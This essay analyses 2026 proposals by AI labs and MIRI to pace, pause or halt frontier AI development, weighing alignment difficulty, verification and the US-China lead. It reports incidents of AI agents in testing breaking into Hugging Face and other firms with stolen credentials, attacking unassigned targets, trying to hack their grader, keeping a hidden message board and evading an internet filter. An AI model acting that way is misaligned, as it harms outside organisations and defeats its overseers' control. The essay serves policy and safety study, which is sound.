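Bowman looks further ahead than the company did. He calls his third chapter the endgame for safety work. He thinks that if people haven't decisively solved the main problems by the time AI is broadly superhuman, they probably won't be able to recover from major errors. If they have, AI systems will do the remaining research better than people could. He also thinks governments will probably be making many of the important decisions by then.

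A commenter on *The Checklist* found this too vague and asked for "a clear exit plan", with an argument that the final state is acceptable. The commenter read Bowman as proposing to solve alignment perfectly and then hand things over to the government, and worried that the government would build wildly superhuman AI as fast as possible. The commenter would rather pause at AI about as capable as top human experts. If people could trust such AIs even on questions they couldn't check, the AIs could spend several years working out what to do next. They might recommend more delay, emulations of human minds or an entirely different kind of AI.

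That proposal is clear about what the time is for, which is an improvement. But it requires AI that has trustworthy judgement and isn't scheming, and it relies on nobody else building something smarter in the meantime. The commenter would use huge amounts of AI labour to help prevent that, for example by making data centres easier to monitor.

In 2026, Anthropic was less certain about how this would end than Bowman had been. It says one of the things it is least sure of is how alignment would be solved, or fail to be, under full recursive self-improvement. Aligned models might discover solutions that people have missed. If they found none, they might be wise enough to halt development themselves. Or today's rare misbehaviour might grow as models build their successors, until people lose control. Anthropic adds that people may be unable to tell which of these is happening. A plan that relies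 on the models to halt development in effect already leaves the most important decision to them.

Shah and colleagues do not say what end state they are aiming for. They leave goal drift and the new risks of superintelligence to future work, arguing that capabilities grow gradually enough for researchers to plan for the next few steps and postpone the rest. That is sensible for a research agenda, but goal drift could be what goes wrong over a long series of handovers. They also leave out structural risks, which arise when many people, companies and AI systems interact and none of them is individually at fault. One example is a careful developer whose rivals race ahead. Their plan could therefore meet all its goals without showing how the world becomes secure.

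### What would make them stop

Most of the documents mention some circumstance in which AI development should slow down or stop, but none gives a precise rule.

| Source | When to slow or stop | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Altman and Pachocki, June 2026 | When an international organisation coordinates a slowdown "when needed" | What OpenAI does until such an organisation exists |
| Pachocki, September 2026 | OpenAI withholds further scaling "as needed" | What counts as need, and for how long |
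| Anthropic, 2023 | When there are signs that alignment is close to impossible | How much evidence is enough |
| *Putting up Bumpers*, 2025 | When training keeps failing in the same way | Whether changing plans means stopping |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | When other frontier developers verifiably slow or pause | What Anthropic does if they don't |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | No stopping condition in their extended abstract; dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards | What happens if the safeguards aren't good enough |

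OpenAI has said the most about the international body. In July, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), Altman said he wants it to include governments and independent experts and to protect against the commercial pressure to race. His models are global aviation safety rules, international financial standards and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which has overseen civilian nuclear energy since 1957. The United States and the Soviet Union both accepted the IAEA, which shows that rivals can cooperate on a dangerous technology, but they kept building up their nuclear arsenals. An AI agency would not serve Altman and Pachocki's purpose if it inspected commercial products while the most dangerous projects continued elsewhere.

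Pachocki's promise that OpenAI will hold back by itself is stronger, because it doesn't depend on anyone else. OpenAI paused some training in 2026, which is some evidence that it will keep the promise. But it hasn't said what would make it hold back, so outsiders can't tell whether it has kept the promise. Pachocki would like auditors, government agencies or international bodies to enforce shared safety standards that every developer must meet before continuing. That would solve the problem if governments agreed to it.

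In 2023 Anthropic came closer to describing a halt, saying that if alignment turned out to be nearly impossible, it might channel its efforts into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". It also said that people should act as though they might be in a pessimistic scenario unless they had enough evidence to the contrary. But it acknowledged that the most pessimistic scenarios may look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. A laboratory that waited for clear evidence of a pessimistic scenario could therefore get it too late, so following Anthropic's principle would mean being cautious even while everything seemed to be going well.

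The company's 2026 position puts more weight on what others do. Anthropic would like the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development, and expects it would join if other developers at or near the frontier did so and everyone could verify it. It thinks one laboratory could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" because it mainly changes who leads. Verification would be hard, since a training run is much easier to conceal than a missile silo and its inputs have many ordinary uses. Anthropic rightly says that a credible pause needs rules for what triggers it, what lifts it and who decides. This essay doesn't set those rules for Anthropic itself, though the company has a separate Responsible Scaling Policy.

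*Putting up Bumpers* also allows competition to influence the standard of evidence. It argues that investigating warning signs more deeply is prudent if other developers aren't already taking much greater risks. There is a reasonable case for this, since a careful laboratory that drops out may leave the field to careless ones. But if every laboratory thinks its rivals are less careful and reasons this way, they will all investigate too little. Shah and colleagues at DeepMind describe the same difficulty, saying that restraint by some developers may accomplish little if an incautious one races ahead.

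Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* and xAI's *Risk Management Framework*, both from 2025, are less ambitious. They cover dangerous capabilities and the safeguards these require, but do not explain how early AI would help align superintelligence. Under its framework, Meta would stop developing a model whose risk it judged critical and could not reduce.

### Whether Anthropic is ready for a ten-year pause

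The slowdowns that laboratories have in mind may be far too short. In *Anthropic, and taking “technical philosophy” more seriously*, a forum critic called Ray asks whether the company is prepared for a pause of ten years or more. He believes Anthropic is sincere when it signals that a slowdown of six to twelve months may be needed, but he most wants it to tell people that developers may have to stop for over a decade.

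He has two reasons for thinking so. First, some research requires a person to think deeply for a very long time and combine many ideas, so adding researchers doesn't speed it up much. Ray takes this argument from Nate Soares of MIRI and notes that such work has historically taken decades. Second, aligning a superintelligence may require extremely precise answers to philosophical questions that people have argued about for thousands of years. Those answers would have to hold up even when a system far more intelligent than people pursued them as hard as it could and came to understand the world quite differently. Ray thinks Anthropic's research culture is "sort of allergic to philosophy", although he understands why, since a lot of long-winded philosophical argument about AI has been worthless.

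Ray gives at least a 60 per cent chance that alignment is very hard, but he thinks even a 15 per cent chance of needing a pause of ten to thirty years would make it crazy for Anthropic to focus on racing. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, agreed that a 15 per cent chance would matter that much, but put the chance at about 5 per cent, and later at 2 to 5 per cent. At 5 per cent, Ray would be unsure how to weigh the danger against catastrophic misuse of AI by a totalitarian state. Their point of disagreement is unusually clear, but there is no good way to measure the probability, and Ray suspects that people who work at Anthropic have reasons to want it to be low.

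Hatfield-Dodds also gave a possibly much higher chance that aligning superintelligence would take years or more of research that can't be done in parallel, using models stronger than today's. This is a large concession, because a pause of several years with more capable AI is still much longer than twelve months, and rivals would be under great pressure to break it.

Another Anthropic employee, Drake Thomas, speaking for himself, doubted that people need to solve the whole alignment problem at once. He imagined an AI with an IQ of 150 helping to align one with an IQ of 155, which would then help align one with an IQ of 160, and so on until AI was capable enough to end the immediate danger. People could then take their time over anything more powerful. He asked at what point critics expect this process to fail, and whether AI would already be useful enough by then.

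Ray found this fairly reasonable but remained worried. The only technology he could think of that might end the danger without raising the same philosophical problems was a way to make people much more intelligent, by uploading their minds to computers or enhancing them biologically. An AI able to invent that quickly would probably be close to dangerous itself. Somebody would still have to stop everyone else from building reckless AI, for as long as that was possible.

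Ray, too, is counting on early AI to help. He can't tell whether Anthropic's leaders plan to use it to align stronger AI or for narrower tasks that buy time. The company would need to prepare differently for each. Aligning stronger AI would require people who can judge difficult conceptual work, while buying time would require inspection methods and governments willing to use them.

If the research would take people ten years and Anthropic can get only twelve months, AI would have to do the thinking ten times as fast, or twenty times as fast if Anthropic gets only six. The commenter on *The Checklist* expects trusted AIs to be able to run much faster than people when a problem needs a long chain of thought, so speed may be the easier requirement to meet. The AI would also have to be good at the kind of open-ended judgement at which current agents are weakest. Ray fears that working with language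 models already draws researchers towards the problems the models are good at solving.

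## Slowing development without stopping it

Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up while development continues. A law might make laboratories wait before using a new model for research, or forbid them to train the next one until their safeguards improve. A durable pause stops or limits frontier development for years or decades. MIRI wants an international halt to progress towards superintelligence, with no set end date.

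Pacing can turn into a pause if the rule requires safety results rather than a set amount of time. A fixed waiting period only delays the next model. But if a regulator blocks the next model until safety catches up, and safety never does, development stops even though nobody planned a pause.

### From a dropped pledge to a call for slowing

In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for mandatory tests covering cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Scientific American reported that Anthropic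 also promised to spend the following months asking governments, researchers and rivals whether a coordinated slowdown could work in practice.

KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists a series of break-ins that AI systems then carried out during tests. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in the company's servers. Hugging Face had detected the intrusion a week earlier. On 30 July Anthropic said that its staff had reviewed 141,000 test runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations. Meta disclosed a similar break-in on 5 August and blamed a misconfigured test. On 18 September Google said that Gemini had hacked three companies in May.

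The training pauses that followed were short. OpenAI announced its two-week pause in reinforcement learning on 18 August and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic disclosed its own pause of several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, after an agent in training got past an internet filter on the 20th. According to the Press Trust of India, it paused all other training in which its most capable models use tools. OpenAI said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. Each company decided for itself when to pause and resume.

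By 28 July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories had signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked only for the ability to slow down, writing that society may need "the option to buy time" to deal with new risks and strengthen security and oversight (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories included Amodei and his co-founders Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan and Benjamin Mann.

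By August people were arguing about when to use that ability. Mowshowitz notes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI's models had shared what amounted to a message board during months of training, and that the company found out only after the attack on Hugging Face. He thinks this rightly alarmed people who had assumed the leading laboratories supervised their models better.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

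On 12 September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it helps to build its successors, and this progress could outrun people's ability to understand and control it. The second is the Hugging Face attack, in which agents attacked targets nobody had assigned them and tried to hack the program that graded them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but no better aligned swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers, possibly causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

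His plan has three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Frontier companies give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they can check training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where such agreements are legally difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that this is possible and anyone can verify compliance.

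Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Most of the slowing would come from the second and third, which no company can take alone. Laws take time, so Amodei also wants companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Amodei thinks it made little sense to slow down in 2023, when people first proposed it, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or attack anything. Studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models do misbehave in these ways, so researchers can learn from them. Carlsmith similarly argues that developers who can slow down only a limited amount should wait to do so until AI can do more of the safety work.

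### What an extra year or two assumes

Amodei believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, if spent on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. Whether that is true depends on how hard alignment is. Let F(t) be the chance that t years of research are enough to solve it. A laboratory that would otherwise have a years, and gains x more, improves its chance of success by

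F(a + x) − F(a)

The extra time helps only if the research takes more than a years but no more than a + x. The table uses invented numbers to compare two views for a laboratory that would have had one year and gains two more.

| Illustrative view of alignment | Chance that one year is enough | Chance that three years are enough | Share of the risk that the extra time removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly careful engineering | 40% | 85% | 75% |
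| Mostly slow conceptual research | 5% | 10% | about 5% |

Amodei's claim is plausible on the first view and wrong on the second. He has to assume that alignment is hard enough that laboratories would fail at the current pace, but easy enough that another year or two would make most of the difference between failure and success. This is roughly the intermediate scenario that Anthropic described in 2023. Someone who agrees with Ray that people may need ten to thirty years would expect a delay of a year or two to help much less.

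In his reply of 2 December, Mowshowitz calls Amodei's position the "operational excellence" theory of alignment, the view that competent work and moderate caution make the risk acceptable. He thinks this is largely true of today's systems. The summer's incidents partly support both men. Better monitoring would have exposed the agents' message board, and better test set-ups would have kept some models off the internet. But neither would have removed whatever led the agents to attack companies that nobody had told them to attack.

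Early trustworthy AI could help developers get more done in the extra time, provided that it speeds up conceptual research too. The Indian Express reports that Amodei would use the time for alignment, better operations, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) and more thorough testing. All of this would help developers make the next model safe to build and use. Pacing in his sense therefore gives them more time to do this for each model, and he doesn't propose a level of capability at which the process should end.

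### The speed limit on self-improvement

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for American legislation with five principles (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Three mainly concern finding out how dangerous a model is. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models, and regulators could block training and internal use as well as public release. The law would also require embedded evaluators at every frontier company, an arrangement based on bank supervision.

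The fourth principle is a speed limit. Amodei wants to prevent what he calls "full" recursive self-improvement, which involves no humans, and thinks AI may soon be capable of it. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) quotes the proposal. A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later frontier models. A qualified agency could extend the wait substantially.

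A wait of this kind slows a laboratory by less than its own length, because research continues with the previous model. Suppose the new model makes capabilities research s times as fast as the old one did, and the wait lasts w. The laboratory then falls behind by

w × (1 − 1/s)

A three-month wait delays a laboratory by one month if the new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and by two months if it makes research three times as fast. The rule slows a laboratory most when each new model is a big improvement, which is also when people have the most reason to want more time. In UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei compares the mechanism to the control rods that slow a nuclear reaction.

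During the wait, narrow exceptions for safety work would let alignment researchers use the new model, while capabilities researchers would have to use the old one. This is the proposal's best feature because it gives safety research better AI first, instead of only slowing everyone down. It also shows most clearly that Amodei wants the time for the bridge, since people would use the newest AI to help align later models.

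The exception could also become a loophole. A better way to train a model to follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, so someone has to decide whether to count that work as safety or capabilities research. If the company decides, it will be tempted to classify much of its capabilities research as safety research.

Anthropic is trying a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will use the model for safety work but not for research on future models' capabilities. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) notes that this came weeks after Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. A day before, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for Gemini's progress, so Anthropic's rivals showed little sign of slowing down.

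Anthropic also postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. It has paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for catching misuse. Dozens of technical staff have moved to alignment, security and safeguards, and more than 100 are following. Amodei says that no incident caused the delay and that he will extend it if progress by January isn't good enough. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he describes the company's voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

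### How much time these measures would gain

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, has estimated how much time the waits would gain. If the 60-to-90-day wait started in January 2027 and applied to every incremental improvement, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay these milestones by about two and four weeks, respectively, if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of rapid self-improvement. These estimates are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs.

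In Lifland's model, the six-week postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Research continues during the postponement, so the company can start the big training run in January with better methods. UA.News reports that Amodei expects smaller-scale research to make up for some of the delay, but by no means all of it. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei still calls six weeks substantial, since leading American companies are often only a few months apart. The postponement could be a real sacrifice for Anthropic and still delay dangerous AI very little.

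Amodei hopes to gain an extra year or two, but even the legal wait would gain less than half a year on Lifland's higher figure. Most of the delay would have to come from a much longer wait or from the fifth principle, under which a regulator would block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI notes that Amodei proposes no thresholds. If models would reach a critical level in two years at full speed, a one-year delay would require slowing development to two-thirds of that speed, and a two-year delay would require halving it.

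Lifland would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, while Amodei prefers blocking models that lack good safeguards. A cap slows development whether or not a particular model is dangerous, and regulators would need to tighten it as algorithms improved. Blocking requires someone to decide whether a model's safeguards are good enough. Lifland accepts that the government should have the power to block, because he trusts companies even less than the government to weigh the companies' risks, but he expects contested judgement calls because risk assessment is immature.

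A few hours after Part 2 appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something similar to the fifth principle. According to UA.News, they want a movable limit on how far superintelligence can surpass people. A company would have to show that it has protected itself against the risks of each tier of capability before moving to the next. The first test would be whether people can see and understand what the model is doing. Altman and Brockman would measure capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Pachocki concedes that laboratories calculate perplexity differently, which makes comparisons hard.

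OpenAI's proposal would rely on standards that companies agree among themselves, and it doesn't specify what happens to a company that breaks them. Amodei wants a law because one careless company could endanger everybody. On this point his proposal is clearly better, since the company that most needs a limit is also the most likely to ignore a voluntary one. But Anthropic's lobbying has not always matched his essays. Diario TI reports that a draft bill from the company, which became public in October, would have overridden state laws, while Part 2 proposes federal rules that states can exceed.

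### Whether outsiders could tell

Pacing works between competitors only if each can tell that the others are slowing down. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. Anthropic had already told investors in a filing on 26 October that it had postponed training a new base model for more than a month. Tech Trenches believes the schedule really did change, because a false statement in such a filing carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept shipping products, releasing Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

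Amodei's answer to this problem is embedded evaluators, and the first results are mixed. Outsiders know about Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment because METR had the right to disclose them. METR could also freely share its broadest conclusions about risk. That might be enough for a regulator who trusts METR, but a rival deciding whether to slow down would want to see more.

Mowshowitz thinks laboratories are giving evaluators less than an employee's full access to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports can restrain a company that wants to game them. He notes that Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to satisfy California law, alongside the scaling policy it actually uses. He supports all these measures but wants to know what happens to a company that fails them.

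### Why Amodei rejects a full pause

In Part 2, Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI has great benefits, including treatments for major diseases, and that people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to think they couldn't.

Amodei's first reason counts against a pause by American companies alone, but much less against one that China joined and others could verify. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone relevant. If he would, his disagreement with people who want a pause is mostly about diplomacy. Otherwise, his case against a pause depends mainly on his other two reasons.

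The benefits of advanced AI are a strong reason not to give it up forever, but a weaker reason to refuse a pause of a few years, since pacing development also delays them and Amodei accepts that delay. Whether a longer delay is worthwhile depends on how much danger it removes, so this objection to a pause depends on his belief that people can build AI safely.

Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei believes this, or of how he would find out he was wrong and then stop. The promise is also much vaguer than the pledge Anthropic dropped from its scaling policy in February, because it depends on what the company believes rather than on whether certain safeguards exist. The change reflects a consistent position, since a company may reasonably refuse to stop alone while asking for a law that would stop everyone. But until such a law passes, Anthropic is bound by neither the old pledge nor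 a legal requirement to stop.

### Whether the lead over China is long enough

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. He doesn't believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligence, even with AI speeding up the research, and he calls the companies' plans for that "nebulous". The United States is nowhere near many years ahead of China, so he concludes an international deal is probably necessary. He reads Amodei as implying that a domestic slowdown could be enough, though he grants that Amodei doesn't say so.

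Even by Amodei's own figures, a slowdown by American laboratories alone would gain limited time. Mathur reports that he puts the gap between American and Chinese models at about 6 to 12 months. Suppose American laboratories run at half speed while a Chinese rival nine months behind continues at full speed. The rival catches up after eighteen months. The Americans make nine months of progress in that time, so slowing down has gained them nine months, exactly the size of their lead. However much they slow down, they can't gain more time than their lead before the rival overtakes them, unless the rival slows too.

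Amodei hopes to slow China's AI development through limits on selling it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against theft, and measures against distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If Chinese laboratories depend heavily on copying American models, they will also slow down when the Americans do. Mowshowitz believes the American lead in pushing the frontier forward is larger than Amodei suggests. So a domestic slowdown could perhaps gain the extra year, but is much less likely to gain the many years Lifland wants.

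Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to buy time and to show China that it is serious, and then to try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. The AI 2040 scenario and MIRI's treaty are two models for such a deal. He would resume development only if negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. Amodei instead seeks an agreement with China while development continues, which risks less if China refuses but puts less pressure on either government to agree.

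### The response from companies and governments

Rival companies welcomed the September essay in general terms. Within a day, Altman agreed on the need to pace frontier development and promised evaluators the same kind of access at OpenAI, according to Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’*. Elon Musk of xAI wrote that Amodei was right. Neither man endorsed the whole plan, according to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Mark Zuckerberg was more doubtful. ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that he implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security.

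Zuckerberg's example shows that a company can delay a model without an agreement, but Meta was free to choose whether to delay and for how long. Amodei's argument is about what happens when a company starts to lose its position because of a delay. Anthropic's latest delay is not a good test of this, because the company's shares rose by about 7 per cent when the market opened after the announcement, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026).

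President Trump refused to slow down, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", but his administration has accepted some measures for pacing development. By the end of September, it had secured a voluntary accord in which leading companies promised to police themselves, and had agreed with China on a hotline for reporting incidents. Amodei welcomed both. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that Part 2 goes further than the accord by including mandatory testing and limits on self-improvement.

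China's response was hostile too. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, and the state-run Global Times called the September essay a "Cold War playbook". Both quotations come from *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a Hot Air commentary hostile to Amodei. The objection has some basis, because Amodei wants China to cooperate on safety while the United States restricts China's access to chips. Those restrictions protect the lead that makes a domestic slowdown possible, but they also give China a reason to see pacing as a way to keep it behind.

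Some American critics want the law to set a permanent limit instead of a slower pace. Representative Greg Casar responded to Part 2 by promoting a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders that would permanently ban superintelligence, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Under such a law, a laboratory that had passed every safety test in Amodei's framework still could not build superintelligence.

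## MIRI's case for a halt

MIRI also wants governments to forbid superintelligence, but not permanently, because it thinks it would be an enormous tragedy if humanity never built one. It believes nobody yet knows how to build one and survive, so it wants governments to stop all progress towards one until somebody does, even if that takes decades.

### How an alignment institute came to want a halt

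Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because he assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. He later decided this assumption was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", a search for mathematical theories of how an ideal agent would reason and make decisions. In 2017 it added a programme that involved much more engineering.

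In December 2020 Nate Soares wrote that the 2017 programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. MIRI scaled back its alignment research and looked for a better plan. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced, supposedly as an April Fool's joke, that the new strategy was "death with dignity" (Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

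In 2023, GPT-4 was more impressive than some of MIRI's staff had expected, which made them think there was even less time. But politicians and the public also took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article by Yudkowsky calling for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs was the most visited page on *Time* magazine's website for a week.

In early 2024 MIRI announced that its first priority was now policy work towards an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its second was communications, mainly to support the policy work, and its third was research. MIRI thought this plan was very unlikely to save humanity, but more likely to than any other it knew of. One staff member dissented in the announcement, arguing that MIRI was better suited to research and could achieve more by persuading decision-makers in laboratories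 than by hoping for major regulation within three years. At the end of 2024 MIRI explained that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

MIRI's argument for a halt has three premises: superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone, people will not solve alignment in time, and they cannot trust AI to solve it for them.

### Whether superintelligence would kill everyone

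In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superintelligence built with methods even remotely like today's would cause human extinction. MIRI's governance researchers summarize the reasoning in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). Developers can't set a model's goals directly, and AI is getting better at pursuing goals over long tasks. A superintelligence with the wrong goals might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them from building a rival, or as a side effect of pursuing something that doesn't require human survival.

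People who expect training to produce the wrong goals often compare it to natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes but produced people who want many other things. The forum post *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* disputes the comparison, arguing that people do care about something like passing on their genes, so the goals developers train into AI might also carry over well to new situations. Today's models already follow instructions in situations unlike their training, and Claude's answers to ethical dilemmas resemble those of a trustworthy person.

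This is a serious objection because it relies on systems that people can observe. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face on their own initiative had also learned to follow instructions. And good behaviour by models that couldn't take over is limited evidence about models that could.

Matthew Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), whose company Mechanize does work that some critics say will destroy the world, call such arguments *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They have a point, since nobody can test a claim about superintelligence on a superintelligence before one exists. But that makes near-certainty of extinction and confidence in survival equally hard to justify.

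MIRI's policy doesn't require near-certainty, however. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would be unacceptable, and in a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of researchers thought the chance of an extremely bad outcome was at least that high. Let p be the chance of catastrophe without a halt, q the chance once development resumes after one, and r the chance that the halt itself leads to a comparable disaster, such as a permanent global dictatorship. The halt improves humanity's chances if

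(1 − r) × (1 − q) > 1 − p

Suppose a halt would cut the risk of extinction from AI by half. If that risk is 90 per cent without a halt, the halt is worthwhile unless its own risk is above about 82 per cent. If the risk from AI is 10 per cent, the halt's own risk has to be below about 5 per cent. A modest risk of extinction can therefore justify a halt, but only a fairly safe one. Scher and colleagues admit that governments could abuse powers to monitor computing and track researchers. They think the current course is more dangerous in this respect too, because it could leave between one and ten people in control of an aligned superintelligence.

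### Whether people will solve alignment in time

MIRI's evidence for the second premise is that companies haven't solved much easier problems. Scher and colleagues point out that users can still get round models' safeguards fairly easily, and that models lie to users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite developers' efforts to prevent this. They expect much harder problems to appear only when AI is so capable that people couldn't recover from a failure.

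Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that researchers would know whether they had succeeded. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of an online supplement to their book, they compare alignment researchers to alchemists, who felt they were learning how to turn lead into gold and couldn't tell that feeling from real knowledge. Unlike an alchemist's mistakes, an alignment researcher's could endanger humanity.

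Critics of MIRI's argument usually answer that people solve most engineering problems by trial and error. On the website for their book, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Yudkowsky and Soares reply that early errors with superintelligence wouldn't leave survivors. But many errors happen before superintelligence. The break-ins of summer 2026 killed nobody, and laboratories learned from them. MIRI therefore has to show that lessons from weaker systems will fail once AI is able to take over, and the evidence doesn't settle whether they will. MIRI's own failed programmes are little help in settling it, because most alignment research now consists of experiments on existing models.

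MIRI's governance researchers make a weaker claim than Yudkowsky and Soares do. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Peter Barnett and Scher (2025) say that it's unclear exactly how hard alignment is and that solving it may take decades. This claim is easier to defend, and it is enough to justify preparing for a long halt.

### Why MIRI would not leave the problem to AI

The third premise is a direct objection to using early trustworthy AI to align its successors. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* quotes Yudkowsky and Soares as writing that an AI able to solve the problem "would itself be too smart, too dangerous, and would not be trustworthy". In their online supplement, they add that people have no reliable source of right answers for training an AI to do this work, and no way to check whether its proposals are safe.

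Scher and colleagues are less absolute. They think early AI may not be able to solve the problem quickly. More capable AI would be more likely to solve it, but also more likely to be dangerously misaligned. The plan would therefore need either an AI that was already aligned or a way to get useful work out of a misaligned one, and they think neither is likely. They accept that the plan might work if companies became much more cautious, but call it an irresponsible gamble.

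*Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous*, an essay from outside MIRI, argues more simply that a company planning to have AI solve alignment is admitting that its own researchers probably can't. On this view, the company is using an untried method on a problem of unknown difficulty. This is a good reason for caution, but it also applies to MIRI's plan, since nobody has ever halted a technology this useful worldwide or made people smart enough to solve alignment.

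In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, AI agents far too weak to take over the world reduced ten known alignment failures. This result is evidence against the broadest version of the premise, but it doesn't address the problems MIRI mostly worries about, which nobody knows how to measure.

Carlsmith's objection that giving up on AI labour now discards the most powerful tool available applies only partly to MIRI's halt. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, and Barnett and Scher say that future AI could help during a moratorium "if we have strong reasons to trust them". The dispute is therefore about whether to build more capable models to get better help. A halt gives up less than Carlsmith fears if today's models can already do much of the work, but if the useful models are a generation or two away, it prevents anyone from building them.

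A late halt might also restrict how people use existing models. Scher and colleagues designed their agreement to stop development before AI could automate AI research. They say that once a model can substantially automate that research, governments must also control its use, which requires more invasive measures. AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, so a halt that began in 2027 might have to limit some of the AI labour that Carlsmith wants to use for alignment.

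### The Off Switch and the alternatives

If all three premises are true, development has to stop everywhere. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A pause by the United States and China alone would probably gain a couple of years before another country caught up. Scher and colleagues therefore want an agreement led by those two countries and enforced worldwide.

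Governments don't currently want such an agreement, so MIRI's more immediate request is for an "Off Switch", Barnett and Scher's term for the technical, legal and institutional means of shutting down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. Building it wouldn't commit anyone to using it, and it could have several levels, for halts of different lengths and for different kinds of AI activity. The laboratory employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for a similar ability. Governments would have to decide who controls the switch and how to avoid false alarms. They would also have to protect it from hackers and from any misaligned AI that tried to use it to shut down its rivals.

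Once somebody used the switch, the first step might be an emergency response to an immediate danger, such as an AI that had escaped from its developer. A pause of months or years would follow, to give governments time to set up a moratorium lasting "years, decades, or centuries". Barnett and Scher compare this course with three others. In the table, "lock-in" means the world gets stuck with harmful rulers or values.

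| Course | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in | MIRI's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
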